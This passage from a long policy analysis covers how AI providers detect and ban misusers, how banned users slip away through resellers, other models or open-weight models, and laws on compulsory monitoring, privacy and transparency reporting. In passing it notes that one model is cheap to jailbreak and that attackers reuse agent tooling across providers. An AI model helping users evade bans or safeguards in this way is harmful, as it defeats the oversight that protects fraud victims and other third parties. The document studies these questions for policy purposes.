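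Resellers pass many people's requests through their own accounts, so a provider can't easily tell which requests come from someone it has banned. If the provider closes a reseller's account, the banned user can look for another reseller. Providers can require resellers to identify their users, but dishonest resellers have little reason to comply.

### Moving to another model

When a provider bans someone, it sees the misuse on that account stop, even if the person carries on elsewhere. Suppose a provider bans 100 people who each do the same amount of harm. Of these, 40 give up and 60 move to another model, where they do 70% as much harm as before. The provider's records show a 100% fall, but total harm falls by only 58%. If the second model were just as useful to them, total harm would fall by 40%.

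No provider appears to have published a study that follows banned users to other services, and such a study would be difficult because each company sees only its own logs. In the clearest case, which involved a refusal rather than a ban, the Chinese operators apparently launched their campaign against Sanae Takaichi even though ChatGPT had refused to help plan it. They could easily replace a chatbot, since OpenAI found that their wider effort already ran its own AI models and involved thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms.

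Casual users are probably less likely to move elsewhere. The number of Grok images on X fell sharply after image generation there was limited to paying users in January, although Grok's own app remained open. Some of those users may have kept making images privately in the app, where the researchers couldn't count the images, but fewer appeared in public replies to the victims' posts.

Hackers can also switch models with less effort than before. Much of an automated attack depends on the software around the model, which gives it instructions and runs its commands. Anthropic notes that anyone can now download such software. An attacker whose tools work with more than one model may be able to switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model, and keep using the same software.

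A ban can still be worthwhile if the person just switches to another model, because open-weight models lag behind the best public services and the attacker may miss an opportunity while switching. But it can also send someone dangerous to a model that nobody monitors. Van Rootselaar's second account was at least on a service that could have detected it. This risk is one reason for a provider to decide, when banning someone, whether to report them to the police, while it still has the evidence and some idea of who they are.

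### Tips between companies

One company's discovery can help another find the same people. In a Kenyan influence case, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account on Anthropic's service. Classifiers are poor at finding such accounts because a post written for a covert campaign may look like any other political post. A tip can include identifying details that the post lacks, such as an email address, a website or the name of a front organisation.

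Anthropic shared findings privately and also published technical traces of some attacks in its September report. These traces let security teams search their own systems for the same intruders. Companies that belong to no sharing group can use published traces, but attackers can also read them and change their tools.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also formally agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. Companies use shared databases of digital fingerprints, called hashes, to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. A hash allows a precise match without anyone passing on the image itself. Nothing similar exists for a hacker's intentions or a violent conversation, so before sending a tip about either, someone has to judge how much of the user's private text to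 disclose.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If five companies automatically closed a person's accounts whenever one of them reported that person, a single wrong decision would shut the person out of all five, and winning an appeal at one would not restore access to the others. A company can avoid this by treating a tip as a reason to check its own records, not as proof. Sharing would not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI missed a second account on its own service.

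### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. Its July update covers the first half of 2026, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the figures in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | Anthropic (2025) |
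| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | Anthropic (2025) |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | Anthropic |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 新智元 |

From late 2025 to early 2026, Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold, so the number of bans overturned per 1,000 rose from about 1.2 to 3.7. Anthropic may have been making more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a decision.

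The low success rate of appeals doesn't establish what 新智元 concluded from it, that Anthropic would rather ban thousands of innocent people than miss one offender. Few appeals would succeed if nearly all the bans were right, or if reviewers seldom changed their minds. The 42,000 reversals don't include all the wrongful bans, because some people never appeal and others lose when they should have won. If only one wrongly banned user in ten got the account back, there would have been 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of the total.

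The totals are also a poor measure of dangerous misuse. Anthropic bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, as well as for violating its usage policy. The 832 hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues studied over a year are a tiny fraction of the 2.1 million bans in 2025. The 11.4 million bans in early 2026 equal nearly 5% of Claude's estimated monthly users, so many were presumably of accounts opened in bulk.

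A wrongful ban can still do serious harm to the user. 新智元 describes independent developers and researchers who depended on Claude for their work and may lose access while they wait for a decision. More bans also mean more appeals for staff to read. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 people working full time for six months.

The Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union additional protection. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they can challenge certain decisions through the company's internal complaints system and take disputes to an outside settlement body. OpenAI's European data is hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI records warnings as suspensions and counts two actions against the same piece of content separately.

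## Laws on compulsory monitoring and the privacy objection

Most of the monitoring and reporting described so far is voluntary, and each provider decides how thorough to be. Governments have begun to require parts of it. Debate over "compulsory monitoring" is often confused because a law can impose any of four separate duties.

### Four duties

A duty to search requires a provider to look for misuse in its users' conversations. A duty to act requires it to respond once it knows of misuse, for example by closing an account. A duty to report requires it to tell the police or another authority about misuse. A duty to plan requires it to write down how it handles misuse and disclose this to a regulator or the public.

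Searching for misuse intrudes most on users' privacy, because a provider has to examine harmless conversations to find the harmful ones. Acting on misuse or reporting it affects only people the provider already suspects, rightly or wrongly, and a provider can write a plan without exposing anyone's conversations.

If a law requires providers to report the abuse they know about but not to search for it, they can avoid reporting by not searching. In 2023, Apple sent 267 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, while Google sent about 1.5 million. The same law covered both companies, so the gap presumably comes largely from how hard each one searched.

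| Law | Search | Act | Report | Plan and disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI and synthetic content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Monitor the model's risks, not every user | Reduce severe risks | Serious incidents | Yes, mainly to the EU's AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act | No general duty allowed | Remove known illegal content or risk liability | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Yes, in most detail for the largest services |
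| US law on child sexual abuse material | No | Preserve what it reports | Yes | No |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | No general duty | Interrupt a chat when a user expresses certain intentions | Guidelines only | Yes |

### China, the European Union and the United States

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal must warn the user or limit, suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. If the model produces illegal content, the provider has to stop it, correct the model and report that too.

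China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, explicitly require providers to review users' inputs and the results, by machine or by hand. The rules cover software that generates text as well as images and sound, and they also require providers to verify users' real identities. The 2023 measures on generative AI contain no explicit duty to search every conversation, and they forbid unnecessary collection of personal information, which gives users some protection from the company. They give much less protection from the state, because the content they ban includes incitement to subvert state power and material that damages the country's image.

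The European Union takes nearly the opposite position on searching. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. A company that hosts users' content can lose its protection from liability if it knows of illegal content and leaves it up. It must tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. These rules were written for services that carry other people's content, and they fit a chatbot awkwardly because the provider's own model writes half the conversation.

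The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories monitor those models after release for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Suggested methods include bug bounties, user feedback and privacy-preserving logs, so a provider can follow the code without having staff read ordinary conversations.

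Signatories also report serious incidents, which involve actual harm, to the AI Office. The first report is due within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for a death. Most of the operations in Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports would probably not qualify as serious incidents, because the provider stopped them early or could not establish what damage they did.

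American federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it. Since 2024, the largest providers have faced fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and $1 million for later ones. Providers must also preserve what they report for a year. The same law states that it does not require them to monitor any user or search for such material.

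Congress has a constitutional reason to keep searches by companies voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If Congress required companies to search, a defendant could argue that the company had acted as the government's agent and needed a warrant. A court might then exclude the evidence, which could make some offenders harder to convict. For threats of violence, federal law lets a communications provider disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it to.

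### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and AI chatbots. Current law responds to harm after it happens but does very little to make online services prevent it, according to the Government of Canada (2026).

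The bill defines a chatbot service as a publicly accessible AI system that holds human-like conversations and can simulate a lasting relationship with a user. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would probably meet this definition, though most people use them for other things. The duties apply only to services whose user numbers exceed a threshold the government has yet to set, and to smaller ones it designates as a significant risk. The duties fall on whoever operates the service. For a companion app built on another company's model, that appears to be the app's maker, an API customer of the model's provider.

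The operator's main duty is to take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. The bill lists seven kinds:

- intimate content shared without consent
- content that sexually victimises children
- content that leads a child to self-harm
- content used to bully a child
- content that foments hatred
- content that incites violence
- terrorist or violent extremist content

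The bill's categories do not include ordinary fraud, hacking or influence operations. Help with a weapon would count only if it fell under a category such as terrorism. Most of the cases in the providers' threat reports are therefore outside the scope of the bill, which is mainly about protecting users, especially children.

#### No duty to search, with a complication

Under section 12 of the Canadian bill, operators do not have to search proactively for harmful content. The only exception is that regulations can require technology that stops people from uploading material that sexually victimises children. Private messages on social media are exempt from all of the bill's duties, but the bill has no such exemption for conversations with a chatbot.

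Section 51 complicates this by requiring a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else. The chatbot must then direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. It can't do that unless software checks every message for such statements. Section 12 does little to resolve this, because it concerns searches for harmful content, and a user's statement that they feel suicidal isn't one of the seven kinds.

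This amounts to a duty to screen, though not necessarily to keep records or let staff read anything. A classifier could run while the user is typing and then discard the result. It would flag many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be about 1.8 million people a week worldwide. The bill also covers suicidal thoughts without a plan, so it would probably apply to more.

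#### Telling the police

Under the bill, the new commission would issue guidelines on when and how an operator should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and what information to send, but operators would not be required to report dangerous users. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the "imminent and credible risk" in OpenAI's policy because it requires only suspicion of a risk.

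Before issuing the guidelines, the commission must consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and if it rejects any of the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations, it must give him its reasons. An operator could apparently ignore the guidelines without breaking the law. If the bill had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI could still have lawfully decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

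But it would have had to disclose more. Each operator must give the commission a digital safety plan that sets out its criteria and procedures, "if any", for notifying the police. The plan must also state how many notifications the operator made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault tells its clients to expect to publish data on how often they notify the police.

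The public version of the plan leaves out the circumstances of each notification and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Operators may also withhold trade secrets and confidential technical information. People outside the commission would probably learn how many notifications a company had made, a figure OpenAI does not publish today, but not how many were mistaken. Journalists and researchers could still ask about a sharp rise or fall in the total.

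#### Penalties and progress through Parliament

The commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with C$20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be C$600 million. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Disobeying a commission order or misleading the commission is an offence, with fines of up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. A company has a defence if it shows it took due care to comply.

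The bill has not passed. Hearings in the House of Commons heritage committee began in the second half of November, and Marc Miller, the minister responsible, appeared on December 1 (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). By December 5, the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments succeed.

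Most of the debate has been about a separate part of the bill, which would bar people under 16 from social media accounts, but some of the criticism also applies to chatbots. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) also quotes an opposition MP who said the government itself estimates that the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance. If Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, guidelines on notifying the police might not exist until the second half of 2028.

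### The case for compulsion

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action has not kept pace with online harms. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why companies would keep doing too little. The economic argument for compulsion explains this from three premises.

**Much of the harm falls on outsiders.** A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using a chatbot may never have used one herself. In the earlier example, an investigation team costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm. If the provider would have borne only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, the team saves the provider $2 million, and a company interested only in profit wouldn't hire it.

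This premise is largely correct, but it supports more than one remedy. Courts could make providers pay for harm they carelessly allow and let the providers decide how to prevent it. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may push the law in that direction. Liability works poorly when victims can't show that a chatbot played a part, or when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, so it can't replace regulation entirely. Monitoring also harms people who have no say in it, such as a novelist whom a provider wrongly reports to the police, so a regulator that counts only the fraud victims will demand too much of it.

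A provider that bans customers for breaking its rules loses the money they pay, which in Anthropic's case is several percent of revenue, and a less careful rival can win those customers. If every provider had to enforce similar rules, none would lose customers to a rival by enforcing them.

The disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's newest classifiers add little to its computing costs, and some business customers prefer a provider with a good safety record. A legal duty also imposes costs, which weigh most on small companies. A $5 million team takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Bill C-34's threshold would spare small services this expense, but it would also leave many of them free to be careless.

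A minimum standard would help by improving the weakest services, which are the ones abusers choose. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 is far cheaper to jailbreak than the best-defended models, so improving those models further will do little to stop abusers who can use Grok instead.

Abusers can avoid a national law by using a foreign service outside its reach or downloading an open-weight model. At most, the law can reduce the help they get to what the best of these alternatives offers. That makes almost no difference for phishing emails, which old open models write well. It may make a considerable difference for finding software flaws, where the strongest models are months ahead. The case for legal duties is therefore much stronger for the most capable models than for every chatbot, and the EU's code roughly follows this approach.

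The premises make a good case that providers left to themselves will do too little, but they don't establish that a duty to search is the best response. A law could instead require each service to withstand a set level of attack by independent testers, which would improve the weakest services without anyone reading users' messages. Such a law would do less about misuse that looks harmless in a single exchange, such as a fraud spread over several weeks, which is the kind of case where monitoring is most useful.

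### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not post online or tell a friend. They describe illnesses, affairs, debts and crimes, sometimes because they believe nobody else will read the conversation. They may also reveal other people's secrets, and those people never accepted the provider's terms.

Comparing chatbots with social media is misleading. Other users can see and report a threat posted in public, but no one else is present in a chatbot conversation, so the provider can usually discover a threat only by examining the conversation. This makes monitoring chatbots both more valuable and more intrusive than monitoring public posts.

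#### Staff access

A company that lets reviewers read conversations has to trust them not to misuse what they see. Access controls, such as Microsoft's, reduce that risk but can't remove it. Insiders at other technology companies have abused this kind of access. In 2022, an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he looked up the private details of the country's critics.

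If the law required AI providers to search more conversations, they would need more reviewers, and the earlier calculations suggest that most of what those reviewers read would be harmless. Wider searches would also give outsiders more to steal, because a store of conversations that classifiers have marked as sensitive would be especially useful to a blackmailer.

#### Demands from governments and courts

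A provider can't be sure of controlling who sees the records it keeps. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The order lasted until September. A later order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The case was not about misuse, and nobody suspected those users of anything.

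Governments are also seeking wider powers to demand records. A Canadian "lawful access" bill, separate from Bill C-34, would create a new kind of production order, and the country's privacy commissioner wants Parliament to limit the information available under it (Bronskill, 2026, *Privacy commissioner calls for new curbs on government's 'lawful access' bill*). Under Bill C-34, the new commission's inspectors could require an operator to hand over information they consider necessary to check compliance. The bill treats users' chats as confidential if the operator has promised confidentiality, but the commission could still disclose them if it decided this was in the public interest.

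A monitoring system is also easy to repurpose. Software that flags bomb-making could flag discussion of a banned party if its instructions were changed. China's rules already treat some political speech the same way as some crimes.

#### Self-censorship

People may change what they ask if they think someone could be reading, even if nobody ever acts on their questions. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell abruptly after June 2013, when the public learned how widely American intelligence agencies monitored internet traffic. The study concerns an encyclopedia and government surveillance, so the size of the effect on chatbots is unknown. If it is similar, some of those who most need an answer, such as a teenager with suicidal thoughts who fears a visit from the police, will stop asking.

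#### How much compulsion adds

Supporters of compulsion can reply that the largest providers already scan conversations, so a law would reduce their users' privacy only a little further. A law can also set limits that a company's own policy lacks. The digital-rights group OpenMedia took this approach to Bill C-34. Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, describes how the group asked for operators to build protection of users' rights into their safety plans and for the commission to be more independent.

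Even so, legal duties can make companies more cautious than the law intends. An opinion article in the Epoch Times about the bill's chatbot rules argues that unclear obligations and fines of up to 3% of revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. This is plausible, because a company risks a large fine for monitoring too little, while a person it wrongly reports may never find out. Clear guidelines, and penalties for both neglect and reckless reporting, would make the incentives more even.

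While monitoring is voluntary, someone who wants privacy can choose a service that keeps no records. The larger loss from a general duty to search is that people who obey the law would no longer have that option, while serious criminals could still run an open-weight model at home.

### What providers keep, and for whom

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history, but the provider may keep other copies in abuse-monitoring logs, training data and backups, each with its own deletion date. Under consumer rules adopted in 2025, Anthropic ordinarily removes a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days. If a conversation is flagged for violating the usage policy, the company may keep it for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A court order can suspend all these deadlines.

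The retention period matters most for slow misuse. Suppose someone makes one harmful request every ten days, each with a 50% chance of being flagged, and the provider investigates after three flags. A 30-day log contains three of those requests, so the chance that all three were flagged is only 12.5%. A 90-day log contains nine, and the chance that at least three were flagged is 91%. But the provider could get much of the benefit of a 90-day log by keeping the flags for 90 days and deleting the conversations after 30.

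Some business customers can avoid having their content logged. Hospitals, banks and law firms often have duties of confidentiality that make it hard to accept another company keeping readable records for a month. OpenAI offers approved API customers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store their prompts and outputs after answering. It also offers a more limited arrangement that keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Under both, OpenAI still scans images for child sexual abuse and keeps those it flags for review. Consumers can't apply for either.

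Classifiers can still block an exempt customer's request as it arrives, but without a history of conversations the provider loses most of its ability to investigate. If someone like the ShinyHunters affiliates stole an exempt customer's key, the provider might notice unusual volume but would have no conversations to examine. Providers therefore tend to grant exemptions to organisations they have checked, and they have become stricter for their strongest models. The 30-day rule for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Amazon's Bedrock is the clearest example.

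### Encrypted and sealed services

Some services go further and try to make conversations unreadable to the provider. The simplest method is to encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, does this with its chatbot Lumo. The server still has to read each message to answer it, so users must trust Proton's promise not to keep a copy.

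A sealed service is designed to remove the need for that trust. Its model runs inside a protected area of a computer chip, whose memory even the server's administrators can't read. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed statement from the chip of which software the chip is running and compares this with a published list. If they match, the device encrypts the message so that only that chip can read it. The chip produces the answer, encrypts it for the user and erases the text. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and the chatbot Confer, from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses a similar design.

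The protection isn't absolute, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such chips. Even when it works, the operator may see who is paying, how often they use the service and roughly how much text they send.

A sealed service can keep its refusal training, and a classifier inside the sealed area can block a request. But no reviewer can check whether the block was right, and no investigator can connect two accounts by what their users wrote. The operator can't report a dangerous user to the police or publish a useful threat report. In this respect, the service is like an open-weight model on a user's own computer, except that the operator can still update the safeguards and close accounts.

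A strict duty to search would make most sealed services illegal, but Bill C-34 appears to leave room for them. Their classifiers could block harmful content and interrupt a user in crisis, and their operators could truthfully state in their safety plans that they have no procedure for notifying the police. The main uncertainty is the requirement to keep all records needed to show compliance. If the commission decided that these records must include samples of real conversations, a service that erases everything could not comply.

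### Designs that reduce the conflict

Providers can choose arrangements between a complete archive and a sealed service. Each gives up some ability to detect misuse or some privacy.

| Design | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Score each exchange live and store nothing | Patterns over time, evidence for the police and a record for appeals |
| Keep the scores but delete the text | Any way for a reviewer to check whether an old flag was right |
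| Keep only flagged exchanges | Earlier messages that looked harmless at the time |
| Show analysts only summaries of large groups of conversations | Rare misuse by one person |
| Require outside approval before staff read a conversation | Speed in an emergency |
| Seal the service but release flagged conversations | The promise that nobody will ever read them |

Deleting the text but keeping the scores is probably the best compromise for ordinary users, because the provider can still notice repeated flags while holding very little that a thief or a court would want. But a score from two months ago may be wrong, and nobody can correct it without the text. Providers that keep only scores should treat old ones as a reason to look at new conversations and should not ban anyone on the scores alone.

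Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and hides groups that are too small, so a lone attacker would not appear. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked unremarkable by itself. Investigators still have to go back to individual accounts to ban the people involved, so the privacy protection applies mainly to everyone else.

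A small independent panel or a judge could give outside approval. This would work well for fraud investigations, which can wait a day, but would be too slow for a threat to attack a school that afternoon. An emergency exception would solve the delay, but someone would need to review each use afterwards, because staff could otherwise easily use the exception to avoid the approval process.

The last design puts a monitor inside a sealed service and lets it send out only the conversations that score above a threshold. The provider could publish the software so that outsiders could confirm what it releases, although attackers could study it too. On a large service, even a very low false positive rate would still expose many innocent people. Users would also have to trust whoever decides which subjects are reportable, because a government that can compel the provider to report bomb plots can later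 order it to report other subjects.

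## What transparency requirements reveal

Requiring companies to disclose information intrudes less on users' privacy than requiring them to search for misuse. But publishing information doesn't reduce misuse unless somebody can act on it, and a bank's security team needs different information than a regulator or a journalist does.

### How disclosure could reduce misuse

The technical traces in a threat report, such as the network addresses an attacker used, help other security teams only until the attacker switches to new ones. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company stopped as early as December 2025, so some of the details may have been nine months old when the public saw them. Private tips can arrive sooner, but they help only the companies that receive them. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations by the non-profit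 coalition Partnership on AI, found that voluntary reports of security incidents speed up the detection of threats, although companies often overlook broader harms to users and society.

To check a provider's claims, outsiders need data they can examine themselves. Researchers could count Grok's images because they were public, but nobody outside Anthropic can count how many of its bans were justified. To do that, outsiders would need either access to a sample of cases or an auditor they trust to examine one, as well as definitions that stay the same from one report to the next.

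Publicity can also put pressure on careless providers if the figures are comparable and customers, investors or regulators care about them. But publishing the wrong figures can make providers less careful. Suppose two services each have 10,000 abusive accounts, and one finds and bans 8,000 of them while the other finds and bans 500. In a ranking by number of bans, the more careful service looks 16 times worse, and it could most easily improve its rank by no longer looking for abusive accounts.

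### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish half-yearly figures, but they don't count the same things.

| January–June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million | No total on its transparency page |
| Appeals | 398,000 (42,000 bans overturned) | No total on its transparency page |
| Reports to the American child-safety clearinghouse | 15,079 | 126,597 |
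| Government requests for user data | Latest report covers July–December 2025 | 146 for content, 620 for other data, 28 emergencies |
| Threat reports | Yes | Yes |

The number of government requests reflects what the authorities want to know, so it may rise simply because more police forces realise that chat records are useful. Some figures are also vague. After a year's delay, Anthropic gives the number of American national-security requests for 2024 only as "0-99", so the true number could be zero.

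Child-safety reports are the most detailed figures, but they are easy to misread. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from software that matches uploads against known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new material, so the total is a poor measure of what people get Claude to create. (Anthropic's three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of its total, and it doesn't explain the difference.) OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or the same image, so its total isn't a count of offenders.

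The size of an increase can depend on what is counted. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, gives OpenAI's figures for the first halves of 2024 and 2025. The number of reports rose 79-fold, from 947 to 75,027, while the number of pieces of content rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. Google also publishes figures on its reports to the clearinghouse, but doesn't say what share of them involve AI.

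For other kinds of misuse there is much less. Partnership on AI concludes that nobody outside the companies knows how common they are.

### Why counts mislead

If each person has one account, the number of bans is the product of three things:

*Banned accounts = users × share who misuse the service × share of those the provider catches*

A provider's bans can rise for any of three reasons. In this invented example, they double from 1,000 to 2,000.

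| | Users | Abusers per million users | Share caught | Bans | Abusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million | 20 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| More users | 200 million | 20 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| More misuse | 100 million | 40 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Better detection | 100 million | 20 | 100% | 2,000 | 0 |

The public sees the same number of bans in each of the last three rows, but in one the provider has solved its problem and in the other two it has twice as many undetected abusers as before.

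If Anthropic was already catching more than about 13% of violators, better detection alone can't explain the nearly eightfold rise in its bans in early 2026, because even catching every violator would have produced a smaller rise. Besides bulk sign-ups, a change of definition may have contributed. In August 2025, Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but the July 2026 edition also lists its consumer terms, commercial terms and regional restrictions. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully.

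Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. OpenAI sent more than eight times as many child-safety reports as Anthropic, but most of the gap disappears when the reports are divided by the user figures given earlier. The rates are about 105 reports per million weekly ChatGPT users and 62 per million monthly Claude users. A monthly count for ChatGPT would be higher than the weekly one and would narrow the gap further. These rates are rough because the Claude user figure is an outside estimate.

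### Figures that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the number of misuse cases per million conversations, which a provider could estimate by reviewing a random sample. If reviewers found 10 cases in 100,000 conversations, the best estimate would be 100 per million, and the true rate would probably be between 50 and 180. Rarer misuse needs a larger sample, because at 10 cases per million, the rate in the earlier monitoring example, 100,000 conversations would contain about one case. Meta publishes a similar estimate for Facebook, called prevalence, so the method is practical. Reviewing private chats at random is more intrusive than reviewing posts, but a provider could have an AI model read the sample and show people only the doubtful cases.

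A provider could estimate how much abuse it misses by checking whether it had already banned the abusive accounts that outsiders identify. If the police, journalists and other companies identified 50 such accounts and the provider had already banned 30, its detection rate for those accounts would be 60%. If they were typical, 6,000 bans would imply about 10,000 abusive accounts in total, 4,000 of them missed. They probably wouldn't be typical, because outsiders tend to learn about the most serious or the clumsiest cases. But if the provider repeated this comparison every year, a rising detection rate would be evidence that more bans didn't mean more misuse.

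Time to detection should run from a person's first harmful request to the provider's response. The ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks, but no provider appears to publish a typical time to detection. OpenAI's European data includes median response times for complaints, which exclude the time before anyone complained. OpenAI also calculates a broad category's figure as the unweighted median of its subcategories' medians. If 1,000 complaints in one subcategory had a median of one hour and 10 in another had a median of 99 hours, the category's figure would be 50 hours.

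A provider could also publish the share of banned users who return. The figure would be a minimum, because the provider can count only the returns it notices. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, OpenAI would not have counted Van Rootselaar, because it had not noticed that the shooter had returned.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. However, some companies also stopped disclosing things they had previously made public.

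Each score below is the percentage of questions on a subject that a company satisfied. "Impact" covers who uses the model and in which products, and "monitoring" includes whether the company discloses misuse incidents.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Impact | 29% | 14% | 29% | 14% | 0% | 29% |
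| Monitoring after release | 57% | 71% | 43% | 29% | 0% | 43% |
| Acceptable use policy | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 69% |

Companies disclose far more about their rules than about how people use their models. None gave detailed statistics on how much its main model is used, which outsiders need to turn the number of bans into a rate.

A company can score highly even if it has a lot of misuse or doesn't know how much it has. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet it told the researchers that it lacked key information about how its customers' users behave. The researchers generally award the point when a company explains that it lacks some information and names whoever holds it. IBM's answer is honest, but nobody can learn from it how much misuse there is.

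The index also gives mixed evidence of how well publicity pushes companies to disclose more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. xAI tied for last place with the image company Midjourney, with a score of 14, but the popularity of its chatbot, Grok, doesn't seem to have depended on the company's openness.

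### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

European law will soon require more from OpenAI. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the European Union, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for the six months to March 31, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the following six months. That 17% growth in users would be enough on its own to raise any count of European bans or complaints by the same proportion.

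Both figures include only people who used ChatGPT's search feature, and it isn't certain how much of the rest of the service the new duties cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and by early November it had not published the text of its decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) conclude in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties clearly apply to search. They also see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess too. Vergnolle makes a similar argument about Grok and X. Much of the misuse in OpenAI's threat reports, such as writing posts for fake accounts, needs no web search, so the duties would not cover it if they applied only to search.

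OpenAI must assess the risks that its service poses to elections, public security, children and fundamental rights, among other things, and take measures to reduce them. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. An independent auditor checks its compliance annually. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the rules.

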